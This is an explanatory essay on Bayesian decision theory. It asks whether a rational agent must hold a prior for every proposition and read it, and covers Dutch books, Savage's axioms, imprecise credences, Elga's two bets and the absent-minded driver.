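# Should a Bayesian agent assign a prior probability to everything, and must it be able to read the probabilities it has?

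## What does it mean for a Bayesian to have a probability for everything?

Bayesianism is a family of views on which belief comes in degrees that obey the rules of probability. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose 1763 paper contains some of the core ideas. Philosophers and statisticians use it to work out how evidence should change belief. Decision theorists combine degrees of belief with a measure of how much an agent values each outcome to work out which act a rational agent would choose.

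Writers usually describe a Bayesian agent as having a probability for every proposition. In August 2012, some users of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, disagreed about that description in *Stupid Questions Open Thread Round 4*. One objected that an agent can do worse by fixing a probability in advance for something that its own decision influences. Another answered that the agent can have such a probability, so long as it cannot always read the value when it decides. The disagreement was partly about the mathematics of particular cases and partly about the word "have", which they used in more than one way.

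### Credences, priors and expected utility

An agent's credence in a proposition is its degree of belief in it, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that a train will be late has a credence of 0.8 in that proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms that most Bayesians accept. The first, probabilism, applies to an agent's credences at a single time. If exactly one of a list of possibilities is true, the agent's credences in them must not be negative and must add up to 1, and its credence in any proposition must equal the sum of its credences in the possibilities where that proposition is true. The second, conditionalization, applies when the agent receives evidence. The agent sets its credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies its credences in the others by a common factor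 so that they add up to 1 again. The agent's prior is the set of credences it had before it received the evidence.

Suppose a homeowner is deciding whether to pay $100 to insure a house worth $100,000. *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), by crazy88 and Luke, the LessWrong user whose question prompted the 2012 dispute, takes this case from a textbook by Martin Peterson. Suppose also that the owner thinks the wiring might be faulty, and an electrician then tells her it is. The probabilities in this example are invented.

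| Possibility | Prior credence | Credence after the electrician's report |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty wiring, fire | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| Faulty wiring, no fire | 0.0996 | 0.996 |
| Sound wiring, fire | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Sound wiring, no fire | 0.8997 | 0 |

The report rules out the two rows with sound wiring. The remaining credences add up to 0.1, so she multiplies each by ten. Her credence in a fire rises from 0.0007 to 0.004.

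To choose, she needs a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how much she values it. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability. Let utility equal dollars here. With insurance she ends up with $99,900 whether or not the house burns. Without it she has an expected 0.9993 × $100,000 = $99,930 before the electrician's visit, so she should decline, and 0.996 × $100,000 = $99,600 afterwards, so she should buy. The break-even point is a credence of 0.001 in a fire. (Utility need not track money so neatly. Luke and crazy88 give the case of someone with no money who values $1 million at 1,000 and $3 million at 1,500. For that person a sure million beats an even chance of three million, by 1,000 to 750.)

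The insurance calculation uses the same probability of fire for both acts, which is reasonable as long as buying a policy does not make a fire more likely. The assumption that the agent's act does not affect which state of the world obtains is called act-state independence. Luke and crazy88 show how it can fail with a decision about stealing a coat, where stealing raises the chance that the police charge you. If they charge you, you would rather have jail and a coat than jail alone, and if they do not, you would rather have freedom and a coat than freedom alone. Stealing is better in both states, so someone who used the same probability of being charged for both acts would always steal.

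Both main decision theories allow for this in the coat case. They differ when an act is evidence of a state it does not cause, as in Newcomb's problem. There, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it foresaw the agent taking only that box, and nothing if it foresaw the agent also taking an open box containing a thousand dollars. An agent following evidential decision theory chooses the act with the best expected outcome conditional on choosing it. It takes only the closed box, because that choice is strong evidence that the million is inside. An agent following causal decision theory chooses the act that would cause the best expected outcome, holding fixed what the act does not cause. It takes both boxes, even though, as a commenter in the *Stupid Questions Open Thread Round 4* observed, it can agree that its expected utility is higher conditional on taking only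 the closed box.

### Risk and ignorance

An agent decides under risk when it assigns a probability to every outcome, and under ignorance when it leaves some outcomes without one. Textbooks also use the term "uncertainty", sometimes for ignorance alone and sometimes for both. Luke and crazy88 illustrate ignorance with a diner who must choose between hamburger and monkfish at an unfamiliar restaurant. Any chef can make an edible hamburger, but monkfish is wonderful from a good chef and terrible from a bad one, and the diner has no idea how likely the chef is to be good.

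Without probabilities, the diner can rule out going hungry, since a hamburger is better than nothing whoever is cooking. To choose between the two dishes, the diner needs another rule, and decision theorists disagree about which one. Maximin, which means picking the option with the best worst outcome, favours the hamburger. But it also favours a sure $1.01 over an option that pays $1 in one state and $10,001.01 in the other, a choice few people would call rational. A rival rule weighs only the best and worst outcomes, according to the agent's optimism, so payoffs of 1, 2 and 100 rank equal to payoffs of 1, 99 and 100.

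Nearly everyone agrees that decisions under risk should maximize expected utility. An agent can turn ignorance into risk by giving the unclear outcomes an ignorance prior, a probability adopted for lack of anything better to go on. The simplest way to choose one is the principle of insufficient reason, also called the Principle of Indifference, which gives states equal probability when you have no reason to think one more probable than another. The result depends on how you divide up the states. A traveller who knows nothing about the weather at her destination gives "no rain" a probability of 1/2 if the alternatives are rain and no rain, but 1/3 if they are heavy rain, moderate rain and no rain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also want credences spread evenly over certain possibilities unless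 there is a reason to do otherwise. An agent can therefore always assign some prior, but two reasonable agents may assign different ones.

In *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that real decisions under ignorance exist. He sees no reason why an agent should be unable to assign at least vague probabilities, and he thinks the rules for deciding without probabilities show why agents need them. Suppose two people find a discarded plastic bag in a park. One offers the other a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain initials on it in green ink, in which case the other owes a penny. Someone following maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome, would refuse the offer because accepting it could lose them a penny.

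One bad rule does not condemn the rest, as Schwarz admits, so he turns to a 2023 result by Johan Gustafsson. Gustafsson lists five conditions that one might expect of preferences under ignorance:

- preferences are transitive;
- adding an option does not alter how the agent ranks the others;
- the agent prefers an option that is at least as good in every state and better in some;
- when only two options are available and they differ just by swapping the outcomes of two states, the agent is indifferent between them;
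- splitting one state into two changes nothing.

No set of preferences can meet all five. Critics have contested several of the conditions, and Schwarz concedes that dropping the last one may not be so terrible. Gustafsson drops it, and instead picks out one division of the states as correct and gives each state in it equal probability. Schwarz suspects that this division leads to bad advice, and finds another version of the equal-probability rule more promising. But he points out that an agent who follows such a rule first adopts degrees of belief and then acts on them, so the agent is no longer deciding in ignorance.

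That is a good argument for getting probabilities before choosing. It leaves open whether the agent had them all along, and it does not cover states that depend on the choice.

### The 2012 exchange

Luke asked whether a Bayesian can turn every decision under ignorance into a decision under risk by using ignorance priors wherever the probabilities are unclear, and so only ever face decisions under risk.

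One commenter said that a Bayesian always needs a prior over the possible states of the world, even if a good one is hard to find, so ignorance in Luke's sense cannot arise. Another said that you can always choose a prior, and that a theorem in statistics gives some reason to do so, but that an agent with limited computing power might do better with some other rule.

One commenter saw no difference in principle between ignorance and risk, but objected that even Bayesians should not have priors for everything. The commenter argued that you "might lose out" if you assign a prior to something that could indirectly depend on your decision. The example was the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell which of two identical intersections he has reached, and whose chance of reaching the second depends on what he does at the first.

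One commenter replied that a Bayesian agent may have probabilities for everything, provided those probabilities are not "logically transparent", meaning that the agent may be unable to access some of their details when making a given decision. The commenter argued that if the correct probability depends on what the agent is going to decide, the agent cannot yet know it, and any value it does know must be wrong.

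Another reply was that the prior stays fixed and the agent decides by conditioning on each act in turn, as in evidential decision theory. Its author was less familiar with the other decision theories, but fairly sure that they all have priors for everything too.

### Three senses of "having" a probability

The objector seems to have meant a number that the agent settles on before choosing and then treats as given. The commenter who spoke of transparency thought an agent could have a probability even if it couldn't inspect it. Someone who says that an agent has a probability might mean any of three things.

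An agent may have a probability as a stored number. Anyone who believes a coin is fair, for example, has a credence of 0.5 in heads and can use it without further thought. This is the simplest case of a transparent probability, one whose value the agent can read when it makes a decision.

An agent may also have a probability in the sense that it can compute it when needed. Few people have a stored credence that ten tosses of a fair coin will give exactly five heads. But 252 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences contain five heads, so the probability is 252/1,024, or about 0.246. The agent's beliefs about the coin already determine this answer, and the agent only has to calculate it. Any realistic Bayesian would have to hold most of its probabilities this way, because it couldn't store a credence for every proposition. Each proposition about the ten tosses amounts to a set of possible sequences,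 so there are 2 to the power 1,024 such propositions, a number with 309 digits.

Producing a probability "on demand" can take a great deal of work. *What's the deal with logical uncertainty*, a LessWrong post, compares a coin toss inside an opaque box with the question of whether the googolth digit of pi is even (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). A device for seeing through the box would show how the coin landed, but only calculation can settle the question about the digit. If every possibility on the agent's list is consistent with arithmetic, probabilism requires a credence of 1 in the true answer, but an agent without the means to calculate cannot tell which answer that is.

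Finally, facts about an agent may fix a probability that is not available to it. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to accept a job offer. Her preferences, her beliefs about the job and her habits of thought may together make it 70% likely that she will accept. Someone who knew all of this could state the figure. She cannot look it up, and because the outcome depends on deliberation she has not finished, she may have no sure way to work it out before she decides. In the meantime, she might have a hunch of 60%. The hunch is a stored number, and it can differ from the one that the facts about her fix.

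There are reasons to take this last sense seriously apart from the 2012 thread. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, people are not perfectly reliable at identifying their own credences. They describe an agent, Jane, who has credence 1/2 that it will rain but is only 50% confident that this is her credence. They add that no one can reliably feel the difference between a credence of .523924357 and one of .523924358. Existing decision theories require an agent to have credences but not to be certain what they are. If Isaacs and Levinstein are right, an agent can have a probability without being able to read it, even in ordinary cases.

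The job offer raises a problem that Jane's case does not. Jane already has a credence about the rain but can't find it by introspection. The 70% is a fact about what the woman is likely to do, and someone could fairly deny that it is her degree of belief, since a friend who knew her well might be 70% confident while she was not. The driver's case is similar, because the chance that he has already passed the first intersection depends on how he himself decides to drive.

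## Do the arguments for Bayesianism require a prior on every proposition?

Someone could deny that the woman with the job offer has a credence of 0.7 that she will accept it, and still think that she ought to have some credence. Bayesians support their view with arguments about betting losses, preferences, and how decision procedures perform in different possible worlds. None of these arguments proves that a rational agent has a numerical credence in every proposition, though some come close. Such a proof would rule out the exceptions that the objector wanted in 2012.

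### Dutch books

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s, thought of a degree of belief as something that guides action. *The Next Swan*, a LessWrong essay about him, gives his example of a traveller at a crossroads. How far the traveller will go to check the route depends on how confident he is in it. Ramsey warned that someone with incoherent degrees of belief could have "a book made against him by a cunning better". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on a similar idea in *La prévision* (1937). He called an agent's probabilities coherent if nobody could use them to inflict a sure loss on the agent.

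In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition A and 0.30 in its negation, which add up to more than 1. It will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent pays $105 and collects $100. This pair of bets is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together lose money whatever happens. If the agent lowered its credence in the negation to 0.25, it would pay $100 for the two tickets and lose nothing.

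Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.75 in A and no credence at all in some unrelated proposition B. A bookmaker can sell it a ticket on A for $75. But the agent isn't committed to buying or selling a ticket on B at any price, so the bookmaker can't use B to guarantee that it loses money. The argument applies only to credences that conflict with each other, so it doesn't require the agent to have a credence in B.

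De Finetti's own version looks stricter because his agent must name one price for each ticket and be ready to buy or sell at that price. He could have chosen a different rule for his betting game. In a 1961 paper, the statistician Cedric Smith let the agent name a lower price for buying and a higher one for selling, and decline to trade in between. An agent that buys at $53 and sells at $73 has no single probability for the proposition, and a bookmaker who sold it a ticket and bought the ticket back would lose $20. According to Vicig and Seidenfeld's *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (2011), de Finetti did not mean his betting scheme literally. He and the American statistician Leonard Savage conceded in 1962 that nobody is willing to accept all the bets it calls for. They saw it as a way to define probability for an idealized agent who has thought the matter through.

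Some Bayesians prefer to justify a rule about belief by appealing to accuracy rather than the prospect of losing money. They treat a credence as an estimate of a proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. A common way to score a set of credences is to add up the squared errors, so lower scores are better. The table compares the incoherent agent with a coherent one.

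| Credences in A and not-A | Score if A is true | Score if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.30 | 0.1525 | 1.0525 |
| 0.725 and 0.275 | 0.15125 | 1.05125 |

The coherent agent does slightly better either way, which seems a good reason to be coherent. But this argument compares two sets of credences in the same propositions. An agent with no credence in B has no error to score for B, so the argument gives it no reason to adopt a credence in B.

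### Filling the gaps

De Finetti also proved a result about propositions that an agent has not yet assigned a number. Suppose that a host is 60% confident that Ann will come to dinner and 70% confident that Ben will, and has not considered whether both will come. Call the missing credence x. The others follow from it by subtraction:

| Who comes | Credence |
|---|---|
| Both | x |
| Ann only | 0.6 − x |
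| Ben only | 0.7 − x |
| Neither | x − 0.3 |

None of these can be negative, so the coherent values of x are those from 0.3 to 0.6. At 0.3 the host is certain that at least one guest will come, and at 0.6 he is certain that Ann won't come without Ben.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this point with a similar pair of numbers in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*. He thought that assigning definite probabilities to A and to B does not commit someone to a definite probability for both together. He used the name "de Finetti's Lemma" for the general result that a set of numbers is immune to Dutch books exactly when it can be extended to a probability function covering every proposition in the language.

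This partly supports the people in the 2012 thread who said that you can always choose a prior. A coherent agent can always fill a gap without changing its existing probabilities, but it doesn't have to fill it. The host can leave x blank. If he later learns that Ann and Ben never accept the same invitation, x must be 0, and he will have to revise the 0.6 or the 0.7.

The gaps also depend on one another. Before the host chooses x, his credence that at least one guest will come could be anything from 0.7 to 1. Once he sets x at 0.5, it has to be 0.8. Lad, Dickey and Rahman, in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, find such ranges by linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity under a list of linear constraints. They also allow the agent to start from bounds instead of exact numbers. Even loose information can narrow the range. Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*,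 describes Bob, who is certain that if P is true then so is Q, and who is twice as confident of P as of its negation. His credence in not-Q must be between 0 and 1/3, but we can't narrow it further.

De Finetti and Savage thought such a range shows that someone, possibly the agent, has incomplete knowledge of the agent's opinions. They did not consider it a new kind of probability. They compared it to a triangle of which you know only the longest and shortest sides. You can work out the smallest and largest possible areas, but the triangle has a definite area, even though you don't know enough to say what it is.

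This is close to the reply about transparency in the 2012 thread, since the agent would have a number that it couldn't state. But the comparison assumes what is in dispute. A triangle with only two known sides still has a third, while it is not obvious that the host has an opinion about the two guests coming together. Jeffrey pointed out that de Finetti rejected talk of unknown probabilities but never claimed that a personal probability must always exist. Jeffrey himself saw no reason why people couldn't have partial beliefs they were unaware of.

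### Savage and complete preferences

Savage's 1954 argument does end with a single probability function covering everything. It starts from preferences between acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world. Suppose an agent can choose between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 if it snows. If it prefers the first, it thinks rain more likely. You can then measure its probability of rain as precisely as you like by comparing bets on rain with bets on long runs of coin tosses. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function fits them.

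One of Savage's axioms is completeness, which requires that, given any two acts, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If the agent cannot compare a bet on rain with a bet on ten heads in a row, the procedure does not produce a probability for rain. So an argument that uses Savage's theorem to show that a rational agent has a probability for everything assumes that the agent can already compare any two acts.

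The main reason to accept completeness is that the agent has to choose. If you offer it two bets and let it take only one, declining both is also a choice. An agent without an overall ranking may also make a series of choices that it can see in advance will leave it worse off, which seems irrational.

But a forced choice does not always reveal a preference. Someone may be unable to say whether she would prefer to get $100 if copper is more expensive in twenty years than it is now, or $100 if a stranger's next child becomes a musician. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the first prize should make her prefer the first bet, but she may well still be unable to say. She will pick one if you insist, but it would be odd to infer a precise comparison of the two probabilities from her choice.

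Economists as well as philosophers have made this objection. In 1962, Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility without the completeness axiom, which he found hard to accept even as an ideal. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler have argued that a rational person should be able to justify her beliefs, and that when the evidence does not favour any particular prior, adopting one anyway is not obviously more rational than admitting that she has none. Someone who is certain to choose one of the copper and musician bets may still have no good reason to assign a probability to winning either.

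Jeffrey thought Bayesians could do without what he called "superhuman completeness". In the system that he and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed, an agent ranks propositions by how welcome the news of their truth would be. Good news and bad news, weighted by their probabilities, have to balance. If learning C would be worth 3 to you, compared with no news, and learning that C is false would be worth −1, then your credence in C must be 1/4, because 1/4 × 3 equals 3/4 × 1. If D would be worth 2 and its falsehood −2, your credence in D must be 1/2. Suppose we know only that you rank C highest, followed by D, no news, not-C and not-D. This order implies that you find C less probable than D, but it doesn't determine either probability.

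Jeffrey imagined an agent with several short rankings like this one, some of which had only "no news" in common. He took the agent's state of belief to be the set of all probability functions that fit the rankings. In his system, more than one function usually fits even a complete ranking. He reports that Savage considered this system a viable alternative to Savage's own. In a footnote added to his book in 1972, Savage called sets of probability measures a "tempting representation" of someone who is unsure.

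Savage's theorem also assumes act-state independence. His framework uses the same probability function to weigh the outcomes of every act, so the probability of a state cannot change with the act. The coat thief in the last section violated this assumption, because stealing made the police more likely to charge him. Whoever uses the framework has to describe the states so that they are independent of the acts, since Savage did not show that they always are. Even then, the agent must rank some acts that nobody could perform, because Savage counts every assignment of outcomes to states as an act. One such act leaves the homeowner with an undamaged house in the state where it burns down.

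### The complete class theorem

The theorem that came up in the 2012 thread is due to the statistician Abraham Wald, who was not a Bayesian, as Jeffrey remarks. It concerns decision procedures whose payoffs depend on which of several worlds is actual. In the simplest case, with finitely many worlds and options, if a procedure does not maximize expected utility for any prior, then some other procedure, possibly a random mixture, does better in every world.

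Suppose that there are two worlds and three options:

| Option | Payoff in world 1 | Payoff in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 4 |
| Z | 1 | 1 |
| X or Y, by the toss of a fair coin | 2 on average | 2 on average |

Let q be the agent's credence in world 1. The expected payoff is 4q for X, 4(1 − q) for Y, and 1 for Z. Whatever q is, X or Y has an expected payoff of at least 2, so no prior makes Z the best choice. This is because an agent that tosses a coin between X and Y expects 2 in each world, as the last row shows, and so does better than Z in both. Neither X nor Y does better than Z in both worlds on its own, so the agent has to randomize.

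That is a strong reason to avoid Z. One commenter in the *Stupid Questions Open Thread Round 4* compared a prior, which weighs worlds against each other, to an exchange rate between two people's utilities. Any rate looks arbitrary, but without one you may end up with a policy that is worse for both people than another you could have chosen.

But the theorem is about whether a suitable prior exists, and one can exist without the agent having it. If we replace Z with an option that gives 3 in both worlds, the new option is best for any q from 1/4 to 3/4. An agent that follows maximin would also choose it, because 3 is the most the agent can guarantee. That agent need not have thought about the probability of either world. An observer could describe it equally well as acting on a credence of 0.4 or 0.7.

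The same commenter also pointed out that if you describe the worlds finely enough, any decision rule is optimal for some prior. For example, a man who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is sunny is hard to make sense of if the worlds are just "rain" and "dry". But if each world also specifies the forecast, his rule is optimal under a prior on which the forecast is always wrong. The commenter's example was a prior on which the universe might end at any step and then reward the agent for having just done whatever its rule prescribed. A prior of this kind can make any rule optimal. The theorem is informative when there are few worlds, but it can't show that the man with the umbrella is doing anything wrong unless we also have a reason to reject his prior.

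The commenter also doubted that the theorem applied to agents with limited computing power. Thirty yes-or-no facts make more than a billion possible worlds, and calculating an expected utility means summing over all of them. There are shortcuts when the facts are independent or otherwise well organized. In other cases, even representing the probabilities may take so many resources that the agent does better with a cruder rule. The commenter was not sure that a rational agent with these limits should have even an implicit probability distribution over worlds.

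Like Savage's theorem, the two-world table also takes for granted that choosing X or Y does not affect which world is actual.

### Which prior?

An agent that fills its gaps anyway has to choose numbers. If it has no evidence, it might give each possibility the same probability. This gave the traveller in the last section two different probabilities of rain, depending on whether she counted heavy and moderate rain separately. The problem is worse for continuous quantities. Philosophers often illustrate it with a factory that makes cubes. Suppose you know only that no cube has a side longer than 2 cm. How likely is it that the next one has a side of 1 cm or less?

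| Quantity over which you spread probability evenly | Probability of a side of 1 cm or less | Price of a ticket paying $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Side, 0 to 2 cm | 1/2 | $50 |
| Area of a face, 0 to 4 square cm | 1/4 | $25 |
| Volume, 0 to 8 cubic cm | 1/8 | $12.50 |

A cube has a side of 1 cm or less exactly when its volume is 1 cubic cm or less, so all three rows describe the same event. An agent that switched between them according to how the question was worded would be open to a Dutch book. It would pay $50 for a ticket on a side of 1 cm or less, sell a ticket on a volume of 1 cubic cm or less for $12.50, and lose $37.50 whatever the factory produced. To be coherent, it has to stick to one description, but coherence alone doesn't determine which one.

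The choice of prior can also determine whether the agent learns anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a researcher who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, and wonders about the next. Suppose she began by treating every proportion of black ravens as equally likely. The probability of n black ravens in a row is then 1/(n + 1), so after a hundred her credence that the next is black should be 101/102, or about 0.99. If she had instead treated every sequence of black and non-black ravens as equally likely, each sequence of 101 ravens would have the same probability. After a hundred black ravens she should then be exactly 50% confident that the next is black, and a million more black ones would not change that. Both priors are coherent, and each treats a set of possibilities as equally likely.

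Most people would prefer the first prior, since they think that the past is some guide to the future. But that is already a view about ravens, or at least about evidence, so the prior does not come from ignorance alone. The question in the 2012 thread was whether a Bayesian can use an ignorance prior whenever the probabilities are unclear. She can, but she has to choose between priors that lead to different conclusions, and she can't base that choice on her ignorance.

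### Ranges of probability

Some philosophers and statisticians would rather admit that there is no single number. Suppose a stranger pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next will be another tube of toothpaste? The example comes from Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), which argues for a single number but agrees that it is natural to answer with a range, such as 10% to 80%.

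In a common version of this view, a set of probability functions represents the agent's state of belief. The philosopher James Joyce includes every function that the evidence does not rule out. Isaac Levi and Peter Walley also think that thin evidence can make a precise number unreasonable, and Walley regards lack of information as the most important source of imprecision. They think even an agent with unlimited time and computing power should have a range, because the evidence supports nothing more exact.

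I. J. Good, an early advocate of ranges, saw that their end points are exact too. If a range runs from 10% to 80%, it's as hard to justify 80% over 81% as it was to justify a single number. He suggested using sets of ranges, and sets of those sets, and hoped that the vagueness would matter less at each level. Jeffrey accepted that the boundaries were artificially sharp but didn't see the need for the extra levels.

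De Finetti objected that ranges of probability widen when they are combined. Suppose the probability that a doctor will visit a patient is between 0.80 and 0.95, and the probability of a cure if the doctor comes is between 0.25 and 0.40. The probability that the doctor comes and cures the patient is then between 0.20 and 0.38. De Finetti thought such figures were of little use because they support hardly more than a rough verbal conclusion: the doctor will almost certainly come, he may well not cure the patient, and it is slightly more doubtful still that he will do both.

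Levi distinguished two ways of understanding a range. A probability is imprecise, in his sense, if the agent is committed to a single number but has not yet worked out what it is, and indeterminate if the agent has no such commitment. Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle shows why the distinction matters. One third of the chips in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You choose between €1,000 if a randomly drawn chip is red and €1,000 if it is black. You also choose between €1,000 if the chip is red or yellow and €1,000 if it is black or yellow.

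Most people choose red in the first case and black or yellow in the second. No single probability function fits both choices. Someone who prefers red to black should think that black has a probability below 1/3, and someone who prefers black or yellow to red or yellow should, by similar reasoning, think the same about yellow. But the probabilities of black and yellow must add up to 2/3, so anyone committed to finding a precise number later cannot justify the usual choices now. If black's probability really is indeterminate, anywhere from 0 to 2/3, an agent can compare the worst cases instead, and the usual choices are then the cautious ones. At worst, red is worth a third of €1,000 and black is worth nothing, while black or yellow is worth two thirds and red or yellow only one third.

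### Elga's two bets

The standard complaint about ranges is that they lead to bad choices. De Finetti and Savage made it in 1962 with an example about tickets. In Vicig and Seidenfeld's version, a vendor offers a hundred tickets that each pay €100 if A is true, priced at €1, €2 and so on up to €100, and another hundred at the same prices that each pay €100 if A is false. An agent with a credence of 0.63 in A buys the 63 cheapest tickets on A and the 37 cheapest against it. An agent with a range from 0.53 to 0.73 supposedly buys only 53 and 27. The first agent ends up €90 better off than the second whether or not A is true, because its twenty extra tickets cost €910 and pay €1,000 in total.

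Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that the problem comes from the decision rule, not the range. De Finetti and Savage assumed that the second agent would judge each ticket separately. That works for an agent with a precise credence, but an agent with a range should compare whole collections of tickets, and it can see that the collection of 80 is worse than the collection of 100 without having a credence in A.

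Elga's argument is harder to answer because the bets come one after the other. Let H be some proposition, such as "it will rain tomorrow".

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

You know that you'll be offered Bet A and then, immediately afterwards, Bet B. You care only about money, and your opinion about H won't change in the meantime. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent will accept at least one bet, since refusing both is certain to leave you $5 worse off than accepting both. Anyone with a precise credence in H can meet this requirement, because Bet A is worth accepting if that credence is below 0.6 and Bet B is worth accepting if it is above 0.4, and every credence falls in at least one of these ranges.

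But if your credence ranges from 10% to 80%, some of the functions in your set favour Bet A and others do not, and likewise for Bet B. So it seems you may take or refuse each one, which means you may refuse both. Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires precise credences. He does not claim that the evidence always settles which precise credence you should have, so two rational agents could still disagree.

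Elga considers several ways to avoid this. You could bet as if your credence were the midpoint of the range. You would then value a $100 ticket on toothpaste at exactly $45. But if the evidence is too thin to support a credence of 45%, it is hard to see how it supports a price of $45. You could narrow your range whenever you act, so that refusing Bet A made you more confident of H. But then putting on a rain poncho would make you more confident of rain. Or you could plan to accept Bet B when you refuse Bet A. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money and has already refused Bet A. When Bet B arrives, her options and prospects are the same as if nobody had ever offered her Bet A. He can't see why she should have to accept it.

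Some philosophers, known as resolute choice theorists, would say that she should keep to her plan because people who keep their plans do better overall. Levi accepted the result that Elga finds absurd. He saw no obligation to choose according to the same probability function in both decisions. I find no decisive argument against Levi in Elga's paper

, and Elga himself says that he has none to add. He can only ask readers to picture someone turning down both bets.

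Choosing the option whose lowest expected utility across the range is highest does avoid the problem, as Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* after correspondence with Seidenfeld. Sahlin and Weirich defend the same rule in *Unsharp sharpness*. With a range from 10% to 80%, Bet A could have an expected value as low as −$5 and Bet B as low as −$7.50, so you would refuse either alone. Once you hold Bet A, accepting Bet B guarantees you $5, so you will accept it. If you refuse Bet A, you will refuse Bet B too and end up with nothing. You can foresee this when you are offered Bet A, so you accept it.

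Elga notes that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, which is strange for a rational agent. Still, his two bets no longer show that every agent needs a precise credence, because an agent that looks ahead can see that $5 is better than nothing even if it has no opinion about the rain.

*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts, 2013) argues that the problem goes away if we treat imprecise credences as vague.

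The dispute continued in July 2026, when a post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, used Elga's view against an argument that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. That argument relies on imprecise probabilities, but they lead to its conclusion only if the agent also leaves options unranked when its probability functions disagree. The rule that Elga conceded in 2012 ranks them.

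Elga also limited his argument to bets on outcomes that the bettor regards as independent of whether she accepts. Ordinary bets on tomorrow's weather qualify, but a bet on the World Series may not if the bettor is going to play in it, because her choices about betting may be relevant to who wins. The absent-minded driver has the same problem, since how likely he is to be at the second intersection depends on what he does at the first.

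## How can a prior on something you control lead to a bad choice?

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing adds 10 to his utility, and studying subtracts 1 whether or not he passes. He has no idea how he will do, so he gives passing a probability of 0.5 and uses that number for both options. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, and not studying has one of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he doesn't study.

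Replacing 0.5 with another number would not help. A student who fixes his chance of passing at q expects 10q − 1 from studying and 10q from not studying, so not studying comes out ahead by 1 whatever q is. A range of probabilities would not help him either, because every number in it gives the same result. The coat thief made the same mistake, and so does a student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, who uses no numbers.

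Our student ignored how studying makes him more likely to pass. Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives its student a credence of 0.9 in passing if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. With those credences, studying is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 to our student, and not studying 0.2 × 10 = 2. Because he used 0.5 for both, he chose not to study, expecting 5 from an option worth 2.

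The 0.5 is coherent. A student who is 3/7 confident that he will study should have a credence of exactly 0.5 in passing, because 3/7 × 0.9 + 4/7 × 0.2 = 0.5. But that figure averages his chances of passing with and without studying, and he needs to compare those chances to decide whether to study.

He could also keep fixed probabilities and describe the states differently. Suppose studying never makes anyone fail. Then there are three possibilities, and his choice affects none of them:

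| | Passes either way (0.2) | Passes only if he studies (0.7) | Fails either way (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Savage's framework needs this kind of description. Evidential and causal decision theorists agree about the student, since studying is both a cause of passing and evidence of it.

### The absent-minded driver

The driver's case is harder because he doesn't know whether he has already made one of the choices that matter. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to take the highway and turn off at the second intersection. Turning off at the first leads into a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he can't go back and spends the night in a motel,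 which is worth 1.

The two intersections look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows this before he sets off, and he isn't allowed notes or any other memory aid. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest imagining the seventeenth intersection instead of the second to make the story more realistic. They also mention a version without forgetfulness, in which an organization has to give the same simple instruction to several agents who act one after another.

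Suppose first that the driver can only choose between always turning off and always continuing. If he always turns off, he does so at the first intersection and gets 0. If he always continues, he gets 1. So he plans to continue and expects to sleep at the motel.

Then he reaches an intersection. A driver who always continues passes both intersections, so he assigns a probability of 1/2 to being at each one. Turning off now would get him 0 if this is the first and 4 if it is the second, an average of 2. Continuing leads to the motel either way, which is worth 1, so turning off looks twice as good as the plan he made in the bar.

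But if this reasoning persuades him, it will persuade him at the first intersection, and he will end up in the disastrous area. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that he might notice this. Since he would have turned off at the first intersection, he would infer that he must still be there and ought to continue. But if he would continue at the first intersection, he may now be at the second, so the argument for turning off applies again.

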